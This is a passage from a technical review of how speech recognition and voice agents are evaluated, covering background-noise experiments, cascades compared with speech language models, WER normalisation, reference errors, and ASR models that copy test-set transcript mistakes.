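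The simulator can also hide the agent's speech errors. In *τ-Voice* and *τ-Elicitation*, the simulated caller reads the agent's words as text instead of hearing them, so a mispronounced code can't mislead it. *EVA-Bench* checked the audio and found many such errors. One system read the airport code LAX as "LEX", and another inserted the name "Pavel" in the middle of a visa petition number. A customer who wrote down that number would have the wrong one, even though the database was correct.

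Logs from a live service record real customers' calls, but usually not what each customer wanted. Suppose a caller asks to move an appointment to the 13th and the ASR system transcribes "30th". The transcript, the tool call and the database all contain the 30th, so the log shows a successful call. An evaluator could find the error only by listening to the recording or after the customer missed the appointment. In Ellis and colleagues' study of cataract calls, clinicians could rate the ASR transcripts only because the researchers had reference transcripts for comparison.

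Invented text is difficult for the same reason. A made-up "thank you", one of the stock phrases that Barański and colleagues found in ASR output, will rarely change a database. An invented medicine could change one if the agent writes it into a patient's record. The log would then contain a consistent account of something the patient never said. A simulated call would expose the error because the correct final state is known in advance, but only if the synthetic audio caused the ASR system to invent the text.

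### Finding the fault

When the database is wrong after a call, the score doesn't show whether the agent misheard, reasoned badly, fell silent or trusted a confused caller. People can find the cause by reviewing failed calls, but not always. Two reviewers examined 90 failures from *τ-Elicitation* and traced 81 to the agent. They classed 42 of those as transcription errors, 16 as logic errors, 6 as failures to detect when someone was speaking and 2 as invented content, and couldn't agree on the other 15.

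Such reviews are slow, and Singh and colleagues' annotators needed about 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. A faster approach is to change one thing at a time. A text baseline isolates the losses due to speech, as it did in *τ-Elicitation*, and key-entity accuracy shows whether a cascade received the right names and codes. OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents recommends starting with synthetic audio and a single controlled request, then moving to saved recordings of similar requests. If an agent handles the synthetic request but fails the recorded one, the audio is the likely cause. Once the agent can handle a single turn, longer conversations can test recovery.

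## Answer accuracy as background noise rises

Background noise is one of the easiest conditions to change on its own. Researchers can add noise in measured steps to a fixed set of spoken questions and compare the transcripts and answers at each level. The wording, the voice and the correct answer stay the same, so a lower score can't come from harder questions.

### Korean questions from clean speech to −10 dB

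Jung and Choi followed this design. They began with 5,774 questions from a Korean reading test, kept those with 5 to 100 characters and no digits or special characters, and selected 1,500. One synthetic voice read the questions. The researchers mixed the recordings with clips of noise at seven SNRs, from 20 dB down to −10 dB, and Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version. Four language models answered each question from its transcript and a written passage, so noise could damage only the question. The table gives each model's F1.

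| Question supplied as | CER | Qwen2.5-7B | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | – | 0.819 | 0.663 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
| Clean speech | 0.032 | 0.813 | 0.652 | 0.841 | 0.863 |
| 20 dB | 0.035 | 0.811 | 0.654 | 0.839 | 0.865 |
| 15 dB | 0.039 | 0.811 | 0.651 | 0.837 | 0.863 |
| 10 dB | 0.047 | 0.806 | 0.652 | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| 5 dB | 0.069 | 0.795 | 0.636 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
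| 0 dB | 0.114 | 0.761 | 0.623 | 0.799 | 0.808 |
| −5 dB | 0.258 | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.710 | 0.718 |
| −10 dB | 0.498 | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

Mild noise did little harm. At 5 dB, all four models kept 96% or 97% of the F1 that they reached with written questions. Below 0 dB, the CER climbed steeply and the answers got worse with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the loss per unit of CER was the same in both ranges:

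clean speech to 0 dB: (0.813 − 0.761) / (0.114 − 0.032) = 0.63

0 dB to −10 dB: (0.761 − 0.518) / (0.498 − 0.114) = 0.63

This model's F1 fell by about 0.06 for every ten more wrong characters per hundred, however noisy the recording already was. The other models' slopes varied more, from 0.67 in the first range to 0.58 in the second for EXAONE, and from 0.35 to 0.40 for SOLAR.

Average accuracy falls in a straight line, but each answer probably stays correct until the transcript loses a word the model needs, which happens at different noise levels for different questions. Accuracy might fall faster for questions with digits, since wrong numbers did more damage than most other errors in the matched edits of tool requests.

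### Which model copes best

At −10 dB, the choice of measure decides which model looks most robust.

| Model | F1 at −10 dB | Loss from written text | Share of written-text F1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.586 | 0.284 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.580 | 0.269 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.518 | 0.301 | 63% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.469 | 0.194 | 71% |

SOLAR has the smallest loss and keeps the largest share, but it has the lowest score. At 0 dB, EXAONE has the highest score, SOLAR has the smallest loss, and Qwen2.5-32B keeps the largest share, though only a tenth of a percentage point more than SOLAR.

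The score itself is the most useful measure for someone choosing a model for a noisy kitchen. The loss and the share are more useful for studying the effect of noise, but the loss makes weak models look too good, because noise can't lower the score on questions a model would have got wrong anyway. The share corrects for this by dividing by the written-text score.

Jung and Choi concluded from the similar shares that the transcript, not the language model, is the main bottleneck. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but the highest and lowest shares differ by eight percentage points, so the language model may also matter somewhat.

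### A warning in the prompt, and errors of one character

Jung and Choi also tried a simple fix. They added a note to the prompt saying that the question came from ASR and might contain errors, and asked the model to infer the original intent. Averaged over the seven noisy conditions, F1 rose by 0.006 for Qwen2.5-32B and fell by 0.002 for EXAONE, 0.008 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.037 for SOLAR. The note can't restore words missing from the transcript. It might also lead a model to reinterpret a question that ASR transcribed correctly, which could explain SOLAR's drop, but the researchers didn't test this.

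Jung and Choi also looked at 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the reference by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on these was 0.647, compared with 0.819 on all 1,500 written questions. They take this as evidence that a single wrong character can seriously harm performance in Korean, where one syllable often carries a whole unit of meaning.

The gap of 0.172 probably overstates the damage, because no text baseline is reported for these questions. Questions that ASR gets slightly wrong may contain rare names or unusual wording that would also trouble the language model in writing. The clean recordings allow a rough check. If the 1,206 cases were spread evenly over the eight listening conditions, there would be about 150 in each. A loss of 0.172 on 150 of the 1,500 clean recordings would lower the average by 0.017, but the average on clean speech fell by only 0.006. This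 check is inconclusive because the cases may well cluster at other noise levels. Asking the model the same questions in writing would settle the matter.

Errors in content words led to an F1 of 0.643, compared with 0.677 for errors in particles, the short endings that mark a word's role in the sentence. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 150 particle errors.

### Differences, ratios and difficulty

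The same problem of definition arises for transcripts. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested ASR systems on 114 kinds of altered speech, including traffic noise, echo and changes of pitch. They used two measures of how much each system suffered:

WER degradation = WER on altered speech − WER on clean speech

normalised WER degradation = WER degradation / estimated difficulty

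The plain difference in WER isolates the effect of the alteration only if the two sets of recordings are otherwise the same. They are when the researchers added noise to the same audiobook recordings. For accented speech and dinner-party conversations, however, they subtracted the WER on audiobooks, so the difference also includes the effect of other speakers and other words. The difference is also the same for a rise from 2% to 7% as for a rise from 30% to 35%.

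The normalised version divides WER degradation by the difficulty of the audio, which Shah and colleagues estimated with programs that predict how people would rate a recording's sound quality. Errors on good-sounding audio therefore count for more. This assumes that speech that sounds clean to people is easy for machines, which is doubtful for accents. On accented Spanish, normalisation raised the ASR model Canary's WER degradation from 205 points to 700. The divisor was small because the researchers had deliberately chosen accented recordings with good sound quality.

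Their English results also show why a small rise in errors doesn't imply a low error rate. Averaged over the non-adversarial conditions, Whisper large-v2 had the smallest normalised rise (13.0, against 17.5 for Canary). But its WER on clean speech was 8.0%, against 6.0% for Canary, so the averages don't show which system made fewer mistakes in noise.

The ratio of noisy to clean WER is an even worse measure when the clean WER is low. Li and colleagues transcribed English questions with five sizes of Whisper in SQuTR, their spoken-search test.

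| Whisper size | WER, clean | WER, 0 dB | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10.3% | 26.5% | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| Base | 8.1% | 18.2% | 10.1 | 2.2 |
| Small | 6.2% | 12.0% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 5.2% | 9.7% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Large v3 | 3.3% | 7.8% | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The largest model has the lowest WER in both conditions and the smallest rise, but only the tiny model has a worse ratio. The search results track the difference in WER more closely than the ratio. With the best search model, the ranking score fell by 0.120 for the tiny Whisper and by 0.033 for the largest, which is between 0.007 and 0.008 per extra point of WER in both cases. The three middle sizes lost 0.009 or 0.010 per point.

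Li and colleagues also measured stability by the standard deviation of each search system's scores over two languages and four noise conditions. A model that searches directly from audio had a standard deviation of 0.054, against 0.070 for the best cascade, and they concluded that direct audio input reduces instability. But most of the cascade's spread comes from its higher scores in Chinese than in English, a difference that was smaller for the direct model. Noise lowered the direct model's scores more than the cascade's. From clean speech to 0 dB, the direct model lost 0.091 in Chinese and 0.048 in English, while the cascade lost 0.046 and 0.033.

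Another option is to compare a model's answers on noisy audio with its own answers on clean audio. *SEE* (2026) uses such a score instead of accuracy. The score measures only consistency, because a model gets credit for repeating a wrong answer. Reporting it alongside accuracy is more informative, as *AnchorPrompt* (2026) does for questions about audio. In one of its tests, adding reverberation lowered a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy by 8.5 points but changed about 24% of its answers. The accuracy drop is a net change, since some wrong answers became right.

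### What a model scores without hearing anything

Dividing a noisy score by a clean one treats zero as the score of a model that hears nothing, but such a model usually scores higher. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) gave text-only models the questions and answer options from two audio tests, without the audio, and every model beat random guessing on both. The models could guess some answers from the wording and from which answers are typical. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a competition whose organizers tried to remove this advantage by dropping questions that a text-only model could solve, which left 3,000 for the final test.

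In the Korean experiment, the models could guess answers from the passage. For example, a model that hears a garbled question about a dynasty may still pick the most prominent dynasty in the text. Jung and Choi didn't measure how well the models score from the passage alone, but extending each model's line from 0 dB and −10 dB to a CER of 1 gives an F1 between 0.20 and 0.30. This is only an extrapolation, but if every model could get 0.25 from the passage alone, then at −10 dB SOLAR would have kept (0.469 − 0.25) / (0.663 − 0.25), or 53%, of what it gained from the question. EXAONE would have kept 54%, so SOLAR would no longer have an advantage in the share kept. Replacing the question with silence would measure the passage-only score directly.

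When the options are fixed, chance sets a minimum that evaluators can calculate. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks evenly among m options for the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k) / m

In a two-way task, half of the guesses are right, so each point of lost accuracy means a two-point drop in k, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, k falls from 80% to 60%. With five options, the same fall in accuracy takes k from 87.5% to 75%. The formula assumes even guessing, so it doesn't hold for a model that answers "positive" whenever it is unsure.

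A model can also raise its accuracy by guessing when it should decline to answer. *AnchorPrompt* adjusted three audio models so that they would refuse when the audio was useless. They then answered at most 13.4% of questions at −20 dB and still refused fewer than 0.3% of questions about clean audio. On a multiple-choice test, a model that refuses this often in heavy noise can score below chance and look less robust than one that guesses. Merely instructing models to refuse worked less well, with one model refusing up to 33.4% of questions about clean audio.

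### Cascades with the same language model

The Korean results so far come from cascades. To allow a fair test of whether speech language models handle noise better, Billa designed matched cascades, which pair Whisper with the language model inside each open speech language model.

Billa compared the systems' answers one by one, using kappa for agreement and McNemar's test for accuracy. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether these split evenly between the two systems.

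On commonsense questions with five options, Ultravox, which contains Llama 3.1, agreed more with a cascade built on the same model (kappa = 0.78) than with one built on Qwen2.5 (0.65). The matched pair did not differ significantly in accuracy (McNemar's test, p = 0.29). Their kappa was 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic. For comparison, two cascades that differed only in the size of Whisper had kappas between 0.93 and 0.98. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85. On judging sentiment, matching lowered its kappa from 0.62 to 0.54.

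A matched cascade controls for the original language model but not for what later training did to it. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared the speech language model LLaMA-Omni with a cascade that used the same Llama model. With written instructions, LLaMA-Omni scored 74.3 overall and the cascade scored 81.4. Training LLaMA-Omni to accept speech had evidently reduced its ability with text, which is the loss that Cuervo and colleagues' choice of baseline was meant to capture.

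### A lead that reverses at 0 dB

Billa's noise test used a babble of several voices at 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and three tasks that should be solvable from a good transcript: news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions. Billa mainly compared speech language models with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B. At 0 dB, the cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, depending on the task, while the speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

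Gemini 2.0 Flash had the sharpest reversal. On clean speech, it was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, but at 0 dB it was 5.6 points behind.

| Two-way sentiment | Clean speech | 0 dB | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% | 80.2% | 10.2 points |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | 88.4% | 85.8% | 2.6 points |

As background noise rose, Gemini's accuracy corrected for guessing (k) fell from 81% to 60%, while the cascade's fell from 77% to 72%. A test on clean recordings alone would therefore have favored Gemini, even though the cascade was more accurate in noise.

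This pair wasn't matched, because Google doesn't publish Gemini's language model. The language model could explain Gemini's lead on clean speech, but it's less likely to explain why the lead reversed. The lead on clean speech also depended on the recordings. It was 1.2 points across all six synthetic voices, but the noise test used only two of them.

### Answers that depend on the tone of voice

Billa expected cascades to match speech language models only when the transcript holds everything the answer depends on. With A for the audio, T for the transcript and Y for the correct answer, the extra information in the audio is

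ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

I(A; Y), the mutual information between the audio and the answer, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. ΔI should be close to zero for the topic of a news story and larger for sarcasm, because a transcript drops the tone of voice.

Systems had to decide whether speakers in 690 television clips were being sarcastic. The cascade with Qwen2.5 was right 60.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini reached 68.1%, so it may have used cues in the voice, although its language model also differs. Ultravox scored 57.7%, Qwen2-Audio 52.8% and Phi-4-Multimodal 61.0%, so direct access to the audio gave the open models little or no advantage over the cascade.

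All three open models trailed the cascades on the emotion test that uses television dialogue, but that test is weaker evidence about tone. In *AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio models, cascades did best on that test but ranked in the lower half on sarcasm. The words of the dialogue are apparently enough to identify most of the emotions.

Billa found that the open models kept information about pitch and loudness in their internal states but made little use of it. Erasing that information from Ultravox lowered its accuracy by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Other speech language models do gain from the voice. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone on questions where emphasis, pauses, emotion or background sounds can matter, though part of that gain came from how the model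 formatted its answers. Billa added noise only to tasks that can be solved from a transcript, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly judgements of tone get worse as noise rises.

### When speech language models win under noise

Jung and Choi also compared a speech language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, the language model that Qwen2.5-Omni builds on. The speech language model had a higher F1 than the cascade on clean speech (0.850 against 0.813) and under noise (0.814 against 0.761 at 0 dB, and 0.630 against 0.518 at −10 dB).

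Part of this lead is unrelated to noise. The speech language model scored 0.850 on clean speech, while the cascade's language model scored 0.819 even with perfect written questions, so the speech language model must be better at reading the passage or phrasing the answer. But the lead also tripled, from 0.037 on clean speech to 0.112 at −10 dB, as the speech language model's score fell by 0.220 and the cascade's fell by 0.295.

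Billa's noise test and the Korean experiment used practically the same cascade but led to opposite conclusions. They differed in noise type, language, speech language model and task. Choi and colleagues, who include both researchers from the Korean experiment, help to separate the effects of these differences. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, as in the Korean experiment, but on English speech in a babble of voices, as in Billa's test. The speech language model and the cascade learned each task from the same written examples. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with the speech language model's score before the cascade's.

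| Task | Written text | Clean speech | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands, all details right | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 98.3 | 87.8 / 82.9 | 65.8 / 60.2 |
| Home-assistant requests, intent | 91.6 / 91.2 | 86.0 / 82.0 | 59.5 / 50.7 | 33.3 / 26.1 |
| Home-assistant requests, names and details (F1) | 83.2 / 83.9 | 65.1 / 59.8 | 42.3 / 39.6 | 22.4 / 20.7 |
| Function calls for a smart-home product | 94.4 / 93.9 | 90.2 / 89.7 | 76.8 / 73.6 | 55.3 / 44.8 |

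The language models are well matched here, since the two systems score within a point of each other on written text. The speech language model outscored the cascade in every speech condition. Its lead on function calls grew from 0.5 points on clean speech to 10.5 at 0 dB, while its lead on names and details shrank from 5.3 points to 1.7. With 3-billion-parameter models, the cascade was slightly ahead on names and details at 5 dB and below. Choi and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

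**Noise type.** Babble can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Omni beat the cascade in babble. The effect of a given SNR also depends on the type of noise. *TELEVAL* (2025) tested 11 speech language models in Chinese. At 0 dB, 10 scored higher in babble than in white noise, but at −5 dB, 10 scored higher in white noise. Jung and Choi used recorded noise clips instead of babble, so their 0 dB results aren't directly comparable with Billa's.

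The speech language model also did better in English, so language alone doesn't explain the Korean result. Language could still affect the size of the lead, because Whisper trails other ASR systems by more in some languages. On Li and colleagues' Chinese recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a CER of 8.8% on clean speech and 17.3% at 0 dB, while Qwen3-ASR had 3.1% and 5.4%. On English at 0 dB, Whisper's WER was 7.8% and Qwen3-ASR's was 7.0%. Jung and Choi tested no ASR system besides Whisper, and one that handles Korean better might have narrowed the gap.

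**The choice of model** is a better-supported explanation. The models in Billa's experiment seem to transcribe noisy speech less accurately than Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa didn't test. *AHELM* measured WER on noisy English recordings from Shah and colleagues' benchmark and found 5.3% for Whisper, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 17.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.9% for Qwen2-Audio. Some of Qwen2-Audio's WER may come from text it adds around its transcripts, such as a statement that the speech is in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, did better than Whisper, with a WER of 3.9%. Billa's result therefore applies to particular models from 2024 and 2025, not to speech language models in general.

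Hearing can't be the only factor, though, because Qwen2.5-Omni made about twice as many transcription errors as Whisper in *AHELM* and still gave better answers in the other two experiments. The task may have helped it. Whisper transcribed the speech without seeing the Korean passage or the list of smart-home commands, while the speech language model had the passage in front of it, or had learned the commands, as it processed the sound. When a word was unclear, it could choose one that fitted, much as Wang, Acero and Chelba's understanding model did with air-travel questions in 2003. Billa's sentiment and news tasks included no written passage that could help a model predict what the speaker might say.

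The better system can depend on the task, even without noise. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Qwen2.5-Omni trailed its cascade on the reasoning puzzles but beat it by 11.0 points on spoken exam questions. A sample of the exam recordings had a WER of only 3.3%, so transcription errors probably don't explain the 11-point gap. How the transcript presents the question and its options may also matter.

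None of these researchers ran Qwen2.5-Omni on Billa's tasks in noise, or Billa's models on the Korean questions. Doing both would separate the effect of the model from that of the task. To test whether speech language models get their advantage from context, researchers could give Whisper the passage or the list of commands as a hint before it transcribes.

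## Why scores from different systems and test sets are hard to compare

The noise experiments had different results partly because they tested different models on different tasks. Scores can also differ even when the model and test set have the same names, because researchers choose different recordings, prepare the text differently or average in different ways.

### One model, one test set, two scores

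Pulikodan et al. and Lu et al. both measured the WER of seven ASR models on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. For the smallest Whisper model, one reported WER is more than three times the other.

| Model | Pulikodan and colleagues (245 utterances) | Lu and colleagues (1,830 utterances) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 44.1% | 13.9% |
| Whisper base | 36.9% | 11.5% |
| Whisper small | 38.5% | 10.3% |
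| Whisper medium | 36.6% | 9.2% |
| Whisper large | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The smaller set doesn't seem to contain harder speech, since the two wav2vec 2.0 models did slightly better on it and only the Whisper models did much worse.

Text clean-up is a possible reason, though the scores give some evidence against it. Whisper writes punctuation, capital letters and digits, while these wav2vec 2.0 models write plain words. A scoring program that keeps punctuation treats "role," and "role" as different words, which would penalise only Whisper. Pulikodan and colleagues describe no clean-up. But punctuation should raise every Whisper model's WER by about the same amount, and the difference between the two papers is 30 points for the tiny model and 8 for the large one. The papers also nearly agree on Whisper tiny's WER for the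 read sentences in FLEURS (14.8% and 14.5%), which would be surprising if only one of them had left the punctuation in.

Repetition loops could explain more of the difference, since Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit. If the 245 utterances average 25 words, 30 points of WER is about 1,850 extra errors, and nine outputs with 200 extra words each would nearly account for them. In *asr_eval*, Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) count any run of more than four inserted words as four, because one random loop can otherwise decide which of two models looks better. Checking whether loops caused the gap here would require the transcripts.

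Lu and colleagues' results table also combines the two experiments, listing their own WERs next to Pulikodan and colleagues' Answer Error Rates, which come from different transcripts. The correlation between WER and Answer Error Rate is 0.89 in Pulikodan and colleagues' own VoxPopuli data, but −0.51 in the combined table. Lu and colleagues say where the answer scores came from, but they also compare those scores with SITAR. Answer Error Rate and SITAR rank the seven models in the same order on FLEURS, but in almost unrelated orders on VoxPopuli (a rank correlation of −0.11). Some of that disagreement may come from the transcripts rather than the measures.

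Researchers can make scores easier to compare by computing every measure on the same transcripts and publishing those transcripts with a list of the utterances. The name of the test set isn't enough, because evaluations can use different numbers of recordings from the same set. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, used 1,842 English recordings from VoxPopuli, while Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists a corrected version with 628.

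### Numbers, spelling and scripts

Before counting errors, evaluators usually convert the reference transcript and the system's output to a common form, a step called text normalisation. Many use the program OpenAI released with Whisper, which lowercases text and removes punctuation in every language. For English, it also expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits.

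Kacprzak and Fraś measured how much the formatting of numbers affects WER. VoxPopuli has two versions of each reference, one that spells numbers out and one that mostly uses digits. Scoring one English version against the other gave a WER of about 1.0%. Converting the numbers in both versions reduced this to 0.3%, while converting them in only one raised it to as much as 1.3%. On a set of Polish parliamentary speeches, the two versions differed by 2.2% before conversion and were identical afterwards.

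Small differences in how numbers are written can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper large-v3 with and without a prompt that encouraged it to spell numbers out. When scored against the spelled-out English references, the prompted version had the lower WER (8.38% versus 8.46%). After they converted the numbers in all the texts, the prompted version had the higher WER (8.36% versus 7.87%). The prompt had made the transcripts match the references' style but had also made them slightly less accurate.

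Conversion also changes the number of words in the reference. Spelled out, the year 1984 is one word in German, three in English and six in French, but in digits it is always one word. When the reference has fewer words, each error elsewhere in the transcript raises the word error rate slightly more.

The clean-up program can introduce errors too. Whisper's program removes commas before it reads numbers, so it turns "One hundred, two, one, one" into "10211" but turns the equally correct "100, 2, 1, 1" into "100 2 one one". A perfect transcript then gets a WER of 400%. Kacprzak and Fraś avoid this by converting numbers before removing punctuation.

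Normalisation rules written for English can do more damage in other scripts. Whisper's basic normalisation replaces marks with spaces, which deletes vowels and breaks up words in scripts such as Devanagari, where many vowels are written as marks attached to consonants. Kacprzak and Fraś cite earlier work showing that normalisation made scores for Indic scripts look better than they should.

Normalisation rules tailored to each language can hide errors. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) removes short-vowel marks from Arabic-script text and Indic digits from text in Indian languages, so a wrong price written in those digits would not raise the WER. The same paper checks whether a model wrote in the right script using the raw output, because normalisation can change the characters that the check depends on.

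Sedukhin and Kostin propose putting the alternatives in the reference instead. An annotator writes {10|ten} {mm|millimeters}, and the scoring program accepts any of the listed forms. This handles cases that rules miss, such as a repeated phrase that a transcript may keep or drop. A special symbol marks unintelligible speech and matches anything. The method takes more annotation, and frequent use of the symbol lowers every system's WER, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary ones.

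### What the reference records, and what it gets wrong

To test how much the choice of reference matters, Mansoor and colleagues scored the same dictation transcripts against both the script and a record of what was actually said. On quiet English recordings, every system set to transcribe word for word had a WER 2.2 to 4.0 points lower against the spoken record than against the script. A Gemini setting that tidies up speech had a WER 0.8 points higher against the spoken record.

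The researchers drafted the reference transcript of what was said from places where the word-for-word systems agreed, which could have favoured those systems. To check for this, they rebuilt it once for each of the eleven systems, keeping only the changes that the other ten supported. No system's WER rose by more than 0.3 points, so the choice of reference explains nearly all of the difference.

The choice of reference transcript matters even more for people who stutter, because the transcript can keep their repetitions or remove them. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 ASR models on stuttered speech and found that the models' ranking depended on which kind of reference was used. A clinician studying the stutter needs the repetitions kept, while someone dictating an email needs them removed.

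Sometimes there is no human reference, and researchers use an ASR transcript of clean audio instead. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) tested this shortcut in comparisons of programs that remove noise from speech. With two older ASR systems, the shortcut changed the ranking of the programs in 16.9% and 18.9% of the samples.

Human references also contain mistakes. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found 1,113 places in VoxPopuli's English test set where four ASR models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. These places affected 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words, and human annotators had also marked 93% of them as wrong. A perfect transcriber would therefore have a WER of about 3% on this test set, where the best models score between 5.4% and 5.8%.

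Artificial Analysis (2026) manually corrected the reference transcripts for VoxPopuli and for a set of company earnings calls. It dropped a third test set because fixing its transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. Corrections like these make scores more accurate, but the new scores can't be compared with scores on the original references.

### Averaging words, sentences and test sets

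Suppose a system makes one mistake in a two-word command and one in an 18-word sentence. Pooling the counts gives 2/20, or 10%. Averaging the two sentence scores gives (50% + 5.6%) / 2, or 27.8%. The two methods differ most when a test mixes very short and long utterances or when a few short ones trigger runaway output. Wang and colleagues state in their tool-call study that they pool the counts. Readers need this information to compare results across papers.

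Leaderboards average WER over several test sets, and the weights they use can change which system ranks first. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes an average that gives equal weight to each company that supplied private recordings, regardless of how much audio it supplied. Artificial Analysis gives half of the total weight to its own private set of 469 recordings. If system A has WERs of 4% and 10% on two test sets and system B has 6% and 7%, B wins with equal weights (6.5% against 7%), but A wins if the first set has three-quarters of the weight (5.5% against 6.25%). Publishing the number of errors and words for each utterance lets readers apply their own weights.

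### Test sets that models have learned

The best public scores may partly reflect the models' familiarity with the test. Lebryk and colleagues at the voice company Hume AI looked for this in 11 open ASR models, using three probes that each target words a model can't get "right" just by listening.

- **Wrong references.** If the speaker says "in a role" and the reference has "in a position", a model that listens should write "role". The probe counts how often a model reproduces the mistake.
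- **Silenced numbers.** The researchers erased the sound of a number from a clip and checked whether the model still wrote the right one.
- **Spelling habits.** VoxPopuli always writes "Mr", and the audiobook set LibriSpeech writes "Mister". The probe tests whether a model switches between them to match the test set, although they sound the same.

The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of the wrong references. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a separate set of errors marked by humans.

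A model gets a lower WER when it copies errors in the reference transcripts. About 3% of the reference words are wrong, so a model that copies 30% of those errors would have a WER roughly 0.9 points lower than an otherwise equal model that copies none. The six leading models were at least 0.7 points ahead of the others, so copying could account for much of their lead.

Other evidence suggests that these models can recognize the correct words. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts regularly leave out the "thank you, Mr President" that opens many speeches. Five of the six leading models always left it out too, and the sixth nearly always did. When the researchers cut the audio down to the opening words, the six models transcribed the phrase in 67% to 100% of cases.

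The researchers also added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip, and tested the models on parliamentary recordings from June 2026, made after the models were trained. These are the shares of wrong references that some of the models reproduced:

| Model | VoxPopuli | With conversation added | June 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
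| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

Adding conversation nearly removed the behaviour in most of the leading models, although the words in question hadn't changed. The models seem to detect the sound of the test set and follow its conventions. Granite is an exception, and Phi-4 copied as many errors on the new recordings as on the old ones.

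The results of the other two probes are less clear. Six of the 11 models switched between "Mr" and "Mister" more reliably than chance would allow. When numbers were silenced, Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of them on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new recordings, but Canary-Qwen did no better on VoxPopuli than on the new recordings. A model can sometimes guess a number from the rest of the sentence, so recovering one doesn't prove familiarity.

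The study doesn't establish how the models learned to copy errors. About 40% of the speakers in the VoxPopuli test also appear in a widely used version of its training set, but the leading models didn't copy errors more often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Other possible explanations are that developers used test scores to choose between versions of a model, or trained on very similar recordings.

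Adding noise to a public test set doesn't necessarily stop systems from copying. With noise at an SNR of 10 dB, Canary-Qwen's copying fell from 22% to 3%, but Cohere's stayed at 29%. Noise experiments that use well-known recordings can therefore give systems the same advantage.

Private test sets are the main remedy. Hugging Face added 11 private sets of English speech to its leaderboard in May 2026 and publishes only averages over them, so that developers can't target a particular accent or supplier. Its default ranking still uses only public data, but users can include the private sets to see how the order changes. The two companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these recordings, but a model trained on similar ones could still have an advantage. Outsiders also can't check the private sets' reference transcripts for mistakes.

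### When the measure changes the ranking

Two teams can score the same transcripts and choose different systems as best if one uses word error rate (WER) and the other uses character error rate (CER). When Sharma and colleagues ran four ASR systems on audiobook recordings, the two metrics ranked the systems differently.

*Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* found a similar split among language models that correct transcripts of people whose speech is hard to understand. These results cover the 1,567 test transcripts that contained errors. Slot F1 measures how well a separate program extracts details such as dates and places from the corrected text.

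| Correction model | WER | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.0% | 52.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on ordinary speech | 24.3% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on impaired speech | 18.8% | 57.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on impaired speech | 19.2% | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on impaired speech | 18.9% | 59.8 |

Qwen2-7B has the lowest WER and Llama-3.1-8B the best slot F1. The two are practically tied on WER, with a difference of only 0.1 points, while Llama is about two points ahead on slot F1. The model in the second row is better evidence that the measures can disagree, because it raised WER by 2.3 points and still improved slot F1 and the study's other measures of meaning and intent.

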